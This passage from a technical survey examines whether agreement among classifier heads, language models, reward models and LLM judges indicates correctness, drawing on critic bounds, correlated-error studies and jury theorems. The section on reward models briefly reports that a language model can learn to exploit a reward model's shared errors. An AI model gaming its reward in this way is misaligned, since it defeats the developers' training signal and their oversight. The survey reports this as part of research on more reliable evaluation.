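| Full features | Domain-adversarial | 100% | 19 points |
| Logits | Domain-adversarial | 75% | 9 points |

This is a strong record for a method that uses no target labels. After non-adversarial training, two competing methods that estimate accuracy came within about 7 points of the true error on average, but they underestimated it in at least 70% of cases. Without the sampling margin, the logit bound's average gap fell to 8 points, but the bound held in only 76% of cases.

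Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker result for domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic provides a way to tell them apart: guess "target" wherever the critic differs from h and "source" wherever it agrees. With equal amounts of source and target data, this guess is right with probability

(1 + Δ) / 2

A critic with a discrepancy of 60 points would correctly classify inputs as source or target 80% of the time. If training makes the source and target features so similar that no critic can exceed 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, even if h is wrong on most of the target data. The texture example with matching shape and colour is the extreme case, where the features don't distinguish source from target at all.

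Rosenfeld and Garg also restricted the critic by reducing the features to their top *principal components*, the directions along which they vary most, and kept as few as 1/128 of them. The bound shrank as they removed components, and eventually it was invalid for a large fraction of the shifts. On one shift they examined in detail, it failed when only 1/128 of the components remained.

They noticed that critics trained more slowly and less steadily at around the point where the bounds began to fail. Their *validity score* measures this. It takes the highest agreement with h on source data that the critic reaches during training, and divides it by the first recorded agreement plus the sizes of all the later changes up to that peak. If agreement rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score is

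0.95 / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 1

If it goes from 60% to 50%, 75%, 65% and then 80%, the score is 0.80 / 1.20, or about 0.67. The score was roughly linearly related to how far the bound lay above the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest trying several numbers of components and keeping only the bounds with a high enough score. They say it was the first measure they considered and expect that others could improve on it.

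The score may help detect a critic with too few components, but it can't reveal a concept that the original features had already lost. Training the critic uses h's predictions and no true target labels, so in the texture example, the training run and the score would be the same whether the intended concept was texture or shape.

Target labels can sometimes confirm afterwards that the assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg checked this for the non-adversarial networks on shifts with at least 500 target examples, using a test with a one-in-a-million chance of error. They confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for full features and 25.7% for logits. The other cases were inconclusive, so the assumption may have held in those too.

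### When training misses the best critic

Even if a permitted head would dissent, training may not find it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (*Beyond Perturbations*, 2020) show that searching for a critic, a head that agrees with h on source examples but dissents on target inputs, is an ordinary classification problem on relabelled data. The data contain many copies of each source example with the label h gives it, and one copy of each target input with the opposite label. The head with the fewest errors on this data is the best critic under their objective, which gives heavy weight to disagreement with h on source examples.

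For linear heads, this problem can be very hard. As *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) explains, linear programming quickly finds a linear classifier that fits every label when one exists. When none exists, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The exact unanimity test for linear heads avoids this difficulty because it adds one target input at a time and checks only whether a perfect fit exists. A critic for a whole target sample would have a perfect fit only if it could contradict h on every target input while matching h on every source example.

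Researchers therefore train critics with a smooth loss that approximates the number of disagreements. Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics from several starting points with different settings and kept the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Their bound requires the assumption to hold for the critic this process finds, which is a stronger condition than requiring that a suitable critic exist somewhere in the class.

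Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, but only when there are three or more classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of picture makes up 8% of the source data and 10% of the target data. Contradicting h on all these pictures would add 10 − 8 = 2 points to the discrepancy. But Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for h's class with the average of the nine other scores. As a result, the total loss on these pictures is lowest when the critic agrees with h, as long as the source share is more than 56% of the target share. Here it is 80%, so a critic that minimises the loss agrees with h and misses those 2 points.

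Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability that the critic assigns to h's class. On 130 combinations of shift and model from Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. Its bounds also failed less often for most values of δ. But when δ was small, the bounds from both losses failed more often than δ allows.

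They also present a proof that minimising the new loss always gives the largest discrepancy. The ten-class example appears to contradict this. The total loss on those pictures depends only on p and is lowest at p = 8/18, or about 44%. If the critic spreads the other 56% evenly over the other nine classes, each gets about 6%, so the critic can minimise the loss and still predict h's class.

The new loss is also algebraically identical to one that Rosenfeld and Garg had already tested and attributed to D-BAT. In their tests, it found slightly less discrepancy on average than their own loss. The two comparisons conflict, and neither team knew the true maximum discrepancy, so relying on one training loss is unwise. Any critic's discrepancy on held-out data is easy to measure, so designers can try several losses and keep the largest discrepancy found.

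Mishra and Liu address a different training problem, which arises where source and target inputs overlap. On these inputs, one part of the loss pushes the critic to agree with h and the other pushes it to disagree. They found that critics then disagreed with h more than necessary, which made the bound too pessimistic. They therefore train a second classifier to tell source from target inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs.

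This reduced the average gap for logits from 15 to 12 points after non-adversarial training. In a test on online comments, where the true accuracy was about 65%, the guaranteed accuracy rose from about 58% to about 63%. However, the bound for logits held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%.

The remedy assumes that where source and target inputs overlap, h is wrong no more often on target data than on source data. This is reasonable when the features record everything relevant, but it fails when they have lost the intended concept. When texture is lost and shape and colour match, every target input looks like a source input, but h's error is 0% on the source data and 50% on the target data. Mishra and Liu acknowledge a version of this problem for domain-adversarial training, where lost information can make source and target data look more alike than they are.

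### Not found, not in the class, or not there at all

A failed search shows only that one training run found no dissenting head. The claim that the head class contains no dissenter is stronger, and the claim that no other concept fits the labels is stronger still. Each claim needs different evidence.

A failed search can be conclusive about the class when it is exact. Goldwasser and colleagues build a classifier on this basis that may decline to answer. It works as follows:

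1. Train h on the source data.
2. Find the permitted head that contradicts h on as many target inputs as possible, with a penalty for source disagreement large enough to rule it out in practice.
3. Decline to answer wherever that head and h differ.
4. Repeat on the remaining inputs until no permitted head contradicts h on more than a share ε of the target inputs.

Suppose the class contains C and the source labels are correct. Then C agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on exactly the target inputs that h gets wrong. If more than a share ε of the target inputs were still answered incorrectly, C would be a successful critic, so an exact search could not stop. When the search stops, the remaining errors therefore make up at most ε of the target sample. The process takes at most 1/ε rounds.

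Here a failed search does provide a guarantee, and it holds for any target data, even data chosen by an adversary. But the class must contain C, and step 2 requires the exact search, which is NP-hard for linear heads in general. The guarantee is also modest. For linear heads on ten features, with 100,000 source and 100,000 target examples, the theorem limits errors to about 21% of future target inputs and abstentions to about 10% of source-like inputs, with 95% confidence.

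The guarantee weakens quickly if the class only approximates C. Suppose the best permitted head is wrong on up to a fraction η of both source and target data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%.

Another approach is to prove that no permitted critic has a large discrepancy, without searching for one. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) does this for several classes, including linear classifiers, when the source inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell-shaped one. One of its tests multiplies h's prediction by simple products of the features and compares the average of each result on source and target data. If all these averages match closely enough, no classifier in the class can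 have a large discrepancy with h. The tests avoid comparing every pair of classifiers in the class, which the paper shows is computationally hard in general.

Even these tests are slow. According to Stavropoulos, the known method for linear classifiers on bell-shaped data takes time that grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the exponent is about 100. Stavropoulos also proves that to give a slightly stronger guarantee, a broad family of algorithms, including common forms of gradient descent, needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

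Proving that the class contains no dissenter doesn't establish that the shared answer is right. In the texture example with matching shape and colour, no consistent head in the class contradicts h on the target data, so better training couldn't find one, yet h is wrong half the time.

Some concept other than h almost always fits the labels, because a rule can copy h everywhere except at one new input. Most such rules are of no interest. Designers want to know whether any concept they might have meant would contradict h, and that depends on human intentions as well as on the head class. In the example, texture is such a concept, and a search limited to functions of shape and colour cannot find it.

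## How often do models agree on the same wrong answer?

Models agree on the same wrong answer far more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. In one panel of four language models, the share of questions on which all four gave the same wrong answer ranged from zero on two small sets of competition maths problems to 14.3% on a broad multiple-choice test. Researchers have mostly measured shared errors in separately trained models, and much less in heads on shared features, which have more in common.

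### Probes on one language model

The study closest to diverse heads concerns *unsupervised elicitation*, getting a language model's best judgement of whether a claim is true without correct answers to train on. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another concept is more noticeable in the model's activations than truth. One of their hopes was that an ensemble would include the right concept even if the most noticeable one was wrong.

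The study ran two versions of each claim through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model. One version ended with a positive answer such as "Yes" and the other with a negative one. For each version, the study recorded the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, at one layer. Each probe is a direction in activation space, and its score for a claim is the difference between the two versions' activations along that direction. All the probes use the same activations, so each one is a linear head on shared features.

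An ensemble adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The directions are either random or the principal components of the activation differences, and there are two ways to weight them:

- **By consensus.** The method goes through the probes one at a time. It adds a probe unchanged if the probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the training examples, and otherwise reverses its sign.
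- **By an easy task.** The method gives more weight to probes that do well on easy labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger. A probe that ranks a true claim above a false one 90% of the time gets about 20 times the weight of a probe that does so 60% of the time.

One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the answers from ensembles of principal components matched factual correctness better than political leaning. The answers from every other method that lacked the true labels, including ensembles of random probes, matched political leaning better.

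The ensembles did not repeat this success on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* concludes that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably.

A rival concept's effect on accuracy seems to depend heavily on how noticeable it is. A third test involved picking the correct one of two solutions to a maths word problem. Adding a line in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen answer cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

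The LIAR result also suggests that the activations represented factual correctness, so the failures there were not due to a missing concept. A weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so a linear head on these activations could track factual correctness at least somewhat better than politics. The other methods used the same activations and still tracked politics.

Unlike the members of a diverse ensemble, these probes don't have to fit any source labels for the task, and no penalty pushes them apart. The study also measures the accuracy of each ensemble as a whole, not how often its members give the same wrong answer.

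### No direct test of a missing concept

No published experiment appears to have removed a concept from the shared features, trained diverse heads on what was left and counted how often they agreed on the same wrong answer. The error rate for a concept missing from the features is therefore known only from constructed examples and theorems.

The nearest substitute compares images an encoder represents well with images it represents badly. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) makes this comparison for medical images and frozen encoders. For each image showing a given disease, the study finds the five nearest neighbours among other images with the disease and the five nearest among images without it, drawing both from sets of equal size. An image is *discordant* if, on average, it is more similar to its neighbours without the disease than to those with it. On chest X-rays, linear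 heads missed the disease in 30.1% of discordant images and 16.5% of the others.

Some images were discordant for most of the encoders. In most of these, at least one head caught the disease, so the heads did not all fail together. But the tested combinations of heads still missed the disease in about as many of these images as a single head did, unless the combinations also flagged most of the images without the disease.

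Discordance doesn't show that an encoder has lost the concept, either. For glaucoma, the typical encoder did barely better than chance on the neighbour test, but linear heads on its features detected the disease better than chance.

Heads on one frozen network may also share errors because nothing makes them differ. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that heads with the same features, labels and training objective can converge on nearly the same predictions, which they call *diversity collapse*. Their remedy rewards heads for disagreeing on blurred copies of the training images. It improved the detection of unfamiliar satellite images, but it does not reward heads for disagreeing on sharp images.

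### The same model twice, or two from the same start

Repeated answers from a single language model are another case in which the "members" share almost everything. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 such answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a maths competition.

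Agreement among the 50 samples correlated positively but weakly with correctness for every model and prompt, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was least useful for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three OpenAI models in the main test. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those, compared with 52% of all its GPQA results. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong on 28% of the results with high agreement, compared with 42% of all results.

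Bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain these mistakes. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran the question, even though each person wrote their own prompt.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to measure the effect of a shared starting point. They trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on different halves of the data, under conditions that led both copies to similar solutions. They built an ensemble from blends of the two copies' weights and compared it with networks trained from different random starts.

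| Pairs of ResNet-22 networks | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Same answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 19.7% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It would be 11% if wrong networks chose at random among the nine wrong classes. The networks in the first row are similar partly because they are blends of the same pair. But even the networks with different random starts, which shared their design and training images, gave the same wrong answer more than half the time when both were wrong. A majority vote was right on 77.5% of images for the networks with different starts and 71.2% for those with a shared start.

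### Hundreds of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern across companies, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the paper took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. All the HuggingFace pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than they would at random.

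Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

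Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that their mistakes differ. Better models also won't necessarily make agreement more trustworthy, because although they make fewer mistakes, a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

### When four models are unanimous

Comparing pairs of models shows how similar their errors are, but someone who relies on agreement also needs to know how often a unanimous answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured this for four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' answers. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects with up to ten options per question.

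| Benchmark | Accuracy of the panel's answer, all questions | Share of questions with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

(The unanimous shares for GPQA and MMLU-Pro follow from the two columns to their right.)

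Unanimous answers were clearly more likely to be right on all three question sets. Unanimity doubled the chance that an answer was right on GPQA, and every unanimous answer was correct on two sets of 30 AIME problems.

The last two columns are easy to confuse because they divide the same errors by different totals. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on 6 of those. Unanimous errors occurred on only 3.0% of all questions, but someone who accepted every unanimous answer would have been wrong 23% of the time.

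The same figures show that disagreement could have flagged most of the panel's mistakes. On GPQA, the panel's answer was wrong on 125 questions, and at least one model dissented on 119 of them. On MATH-500, at least one model dissented on 20 of the 22 wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, no model dissented on 143 of the 542 wrong answers, so a check based only on disagreement would have missed about a quarter of the mistakes.

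Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA one by one. Two were grading mistakes, in which the models' answer was correct but in a different format from the reference answer. Counting those as correct raises unanimous accuracy from 76.9% to about 85%. In the other four, the models had followed the same convention or habit. All four gave an enthalpy of formation in kilojoules per mole, for example, where the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. All four also linked an absorption line to the hydrogen signal that astronomers most often associate with such lines, and that was wrong in this case. (The case study counts no unanimous errors on 530 pooled maths questions, which conflicts with the two on MATH-500 implied by the table.)

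### Why the make-up of the panel matters

A panel can be unanimously wrong only if all its members fail on the same question and give the same wrong answer. How often they fail together depends on how accurate they are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Liu measured the correlation between two members' errors in three kinds of panel. Averaged over five benchmarks, it was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different developers.

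Suppose each of four models is wrong on 40% of questions. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of questions. In Liu's statistical model, where some questions are harder than others for all four, an error correlation of 0.47 raises this to about 18%, and 0.68 raises it to about 26%.

The format of a question affects whether models that are all wrong give the same answer. Four models that fail on a maths problem can produce four different wrong numbers, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. This helps explain why unanimous errors were much rarer on maths than on MMLU-Pro.

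But the mixed-developer panel's better average came from only two of the five benchmarks. On the other three, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than the mixed panel's. When Liu matched panels for size and accuracy, distinct models beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME problems. On the 2025 problems and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

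### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. But if the average includes questions that only one model got wrong, some of the measured agreement is automatic.

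A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models tend to fail on the same questions.

The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. Their combined vote scored roughly 10 points higher and beat 11 of them. The vote gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest, which would limit the vote's accuracy even if the models' errors were less alike. The best model alone would have done better than the vote, but identifying it requires correct answers to check the models against.

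All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was correct at least 95% of the time. Again, there was no correct model to flag the errors on those 5 questions by disagreeing.

### Reward models and judges

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score answers. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and an early proposal for preventing this was to use an ensemble of reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed of the final training stage. But even separately pretrained members sometimes all made similar errors, which the language model could exploit.

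More recent work finds the same weakness in language models that judge which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgments as training data and sometimes keep only the examples on which several judges agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark. Each judge was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, that means both are wrong on about 5% of pairs instead of about 0.6%.

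Choosing models from different companies again made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one. A mixed panel of 11 such judges was less accurate than the three leading judges on RewardBench (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a second set of responses that tests safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

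Changing only the random seed varied the errors less than changing the model, as it had for reward models. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Hossain and colleagues also warn that if errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

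### Why a shared error need not mean a missing concept

The rate of shared errors alone can't show that the heads were unable to express the right concept. In the earlier example with shape, colour and texture, the features had lost texture, and the shape and colour heads agreed on a wrong answer for 25% of inputs. If the features had kept texture but training had produced the same two heads, the rate would also have been 25%.

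Shared errors had several other causes in the language-model studies. The models that gave an enthalpy per mole could surely have converted it to a value per gram, so their shared mistake came from habit rather than a missing concept. Some of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a document missing from the prompt, or to a court ruling that came after the models' training data. The models lacked that information, and a different set of heads or features would not have supplied it.

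Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of two others. Two models that fail independently will then pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), compared with one-third if they chose among the three at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice doesn't correct for this, so part of the excess they found may come from tempting options.

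Repeated samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares these wrong majorities with what simpler statistical baselines would produce. For the open-weight models it tested, the baselines essentially explained the agreement, so it was not evidence of additional correlated error.

Mistakes in the reference labels can make accurate models look as though they fail together. Suppose two judges are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be right on the mislabelled pairs, but both will be marked wrong. Each judge's measured error rate is then 7.7%, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.33, although their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had only a small effect, but they checked this for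 the open-weight judges, which make many more mistakes of their own. The effect could be larger for judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

All these rates also come from questions that someone had already answered. They leave out any concept that nobody has labelled separately from competing concepts, as do the tests of whether features keep a concept.

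## How much should agreement raise confidence?

Agreement among diverse heads should greatly reduce the suspicion that the source labels are ambiguous, but it should hardly change the suspicion that no head can express the intended concept. Both effects follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

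### Three explanations for agreement

Suppose that training pushed the heads to differ and they still gave the same prediction on every input in the target sample. There are three possibilities:

1. The concept is identified. Some permitted head can express C, and every other permitted rule that fits the source labels matches C on the sample.
2. The concept is expressible but still ambiguous. A permitted rival differs from C on the sample, but training did not produce heads that disagree.
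3. The concept is inexpressible. No permitted head can reproduce C, because the shared features have lost it or the head class is too narrow.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real ensemble.

| Possibility | Prior | Probability of agreement | Product | After agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.857 |
| Expressible but ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
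| Inexpressible | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

The 0.95 allows for heads that give up a little accuracy on the source labels in order to differ. The 0.05 is the chance that training misses a rival that exists. The 0.8 is less than 1 because heads that can't express C don't have to settle on the same substitute, though they may, as the linear heads did for the light with two switches.

When the heads agree, confidence that the concept is identified rises from 60% to about 86%. Almost all of the gain comes from ruling out ordinary ambiguity, whose probability falls from 30% to about 2%. The probability of inexpressibility rises slightly, from 10% to 12%, so it goes from a third as likely as ambiguity to more than five times as likely. A designer who forgot about inexpressibility, and started with two-to-one odds against ambiguity, would end up 97% confident that the concept is identified.

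Agreement raises the probability of an explanation if agreement was more likely under that explanation than it was overall. The overall probability of agreement is the sum of the products, 0.665, so inexpressibility, at 0.8, becomes more likely. If the heads had disagreed, the probabilities would be about 9% for identified, 85% for ambiguous and 6% for inexpressible. Inexpressibility is therefore at 12% after agreement and 6% after disagreement, so the test provides a lot of evidence about ambiguity but very little about a missing concept.

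Adding heads, or training them better, mainly lowers the 0.05. Even if it fell to zero, confidence would rise only from 85.7% to 87.7%, and the remaining 12.3% would all be inexpressibility. The ratio between the first and third possibilities shows why:

identified : inexpressible = (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.95 / 0.8) ≈ 7.1

The odds that the concept is identified rather than inexpressible don't depend on the probability of agreement under ambiguity. As heads are added, the odds change according to how often the heads would agree if the concept were inexpressible, compared with how often they would agree if it were identified. Suppose each extra head has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement when the concept is inexpressible and no chance when it is identified. Ten more unanimous heads then raise the odds from 7.1:1 to about 20:1, and confidence to about 95%. But every linear head that fits the labels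 for the light gives the same wrong answer, so an extra linear head is certain to agree, and the odds stay at 7.1:1 however many the designer adds.

The priors matter just as much. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there is a 60% chance after the heads agree that the concept is identified and a 38% chance that it is inexpressible. The heads' predictions can't supply these priors.

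Heads that can't express the concept may still be right on most inputs, so a 12% chance that the heads can't express it may add less than 12 percentage points to the expected error rate. If they would be wrong on half the target data, as the heads that lacked texture were, it adds about 6 percentage points.

### Votes with a common cause

The intuition that many agreeing heads must be right resembles Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this conclusion controversial, and much later work replaces the theorem's premises with more realistic ones.

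Heads on shared features are more likely to violate the independence premise than any other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. They worked mainly with numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derived a similar result for votes.

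Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose each voter is right with probability p, and any two votes have correlation γ. The share of right votes among n voters then has variance

p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)γ] / n

For m independent voters the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

If the correlation between voters is γ, n voters count as m independent ones, and m approaches 1/γ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.12, 100 voters count as about 7.8 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that above 8.3. At the correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between language models from different developers, a panel of four counts as about 1.7.

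The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Two committees can both have an average accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.12 but different majority error rates. Members of the first are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. If that committee is very large, its majority is almost always right, because its members do better than chance on every question. Members of the second are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. If that committee is very large, its majority is almost always wrong on the remaining tenth. Aksu proves that the error rate of a very large committee approaches the share of cases in which the common cause pushes its members' accuracy below one half.

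Low correlation doesn't guarantee that agreement is evidence of a correct answer, either. In the example with shape, colour and texture, the shape and colour heads make uncorrelated errors when all eight inputs are equally common, so the formula counts them as two full voters. But each head is right only half the time, and when they agree, their shared answer is also right only half the time.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, modelled a common cause of jurors' votes that closely resembles the features classifier heads share. Instead of each juror getting a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty, as in Condorcet's model, the truth produces one body of evidence, and every juror sees only that. Jurors may interpret it differently, and each has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. But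 the evidence can be misleading, for instance if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading of the evidence. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For classifier heads, the evidence is φ(x), and the same structure gives Chang and Zhang's floor on the error rate.

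The limit applies to unanimous verdicts too. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right 74% of the time. If five jurors all vote "guilty", the probability of guilt is 89.9%. Treating them as five independent jurors with 74% accuracy would give 99.5%. Adding more jurors who agree can bring the true probability closer to 90% but never above it. In the published version, Dietrich and List (2004) add that, depending on the standard of proof, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

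### When errors spread over several wrong answers

Agreement is safer when wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into an exact condition. They consider one model that answers the same question many times, each time about a different drawing of the same chart. Let

- P(a*) be the share of responses that give the correct answer a*
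- β be the share that give the most common wrong answer
- π be the share that give the most common answer of all, which is the level of agreement

The errors are *diffuse at level L* if no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of all the wrong responses:

β ≤ (1 − P(a*)) / L

If the most common answer is wrong, then π equals β, so

π ≤ (1 − P(a*)) / L ≤ 1/L

If agreement exceeds 1/L, the most common answer must therefore be correct. For example, 60% agreement is enough when L is 2, and anything above one-third is enough when L is 3.

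With two classes, all wrong responses give the same answer, so L is 1 and the threshold is 100%, which agreement can't exceed. This result therefore gives no certificate when ten heads, or even a thousand, unanimously call a picture "camel." Adding classes helps only if the errors spread over them. If a classifier for ten kinds of animal had heads that all relied on the ground, they would still call a cow on a beach "camel" every time.

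Calculating L requires the correct answers. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore propose measuring it on questions with known answers and applying the threshold elsewhere, which assumes that errors are just as diffuse on the new questions. That assumption is hard to defend for a missing concept, because the labelled questions may leave out the inputs that would reveal the gap.

One test used charts that a program drew from data, so the correct answers were known exactly. The program drew each chart in eight styles, which differed in plotting software, colours, fonts and so on. Three small open-weight models that accept images each answered 1,050 questions about the charts, once for each style. The models were almost never right when agreement among the eight answers was lowest, but were right on 86 to 92% of questions when it was highest. Agreement was a useful signal, but even at its highest,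 about one in ten answers was wrong.

Khanbayov and Kurban also measured L on the questions where a model's most common answer was wrong. The median was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to a threshold of 67 to 75% agreement. But in 27 to 31% of these cases, all the wrong responses were the same, so L was exactly 1 and no threshold below 100% could have certified every answer in the test.

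Small samples of responses also exaggerate agreement, because chance partly determines which answer is most common. If the true shares of four answers are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the most common answer in a sample of eight has an average share of about 54%. In a sample of two, the average is 67%.

The kind of variation mattered more than the amount. Two drawings of the same chart got different answers 46% of the time when they were made with different plotting software and 36% of the time when made with the same software. Most other style changes had no detectable effect. This suggests that varying the last layer many times may reveal less than varying the features once. Even changing the whole model doesn't always expose an error. In a small exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer.

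Training a model to agree with itself can also make agreement less informative. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of the models five times, using its own majority answers as labels. On chart types left out of the fine-tuning, agreement rose in every run, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. When the majority answer was wrong, fine-tuning reinforced it. Diverse heads are less prone to this problem because their training pushes them to disagree.

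### The dispute over robust models

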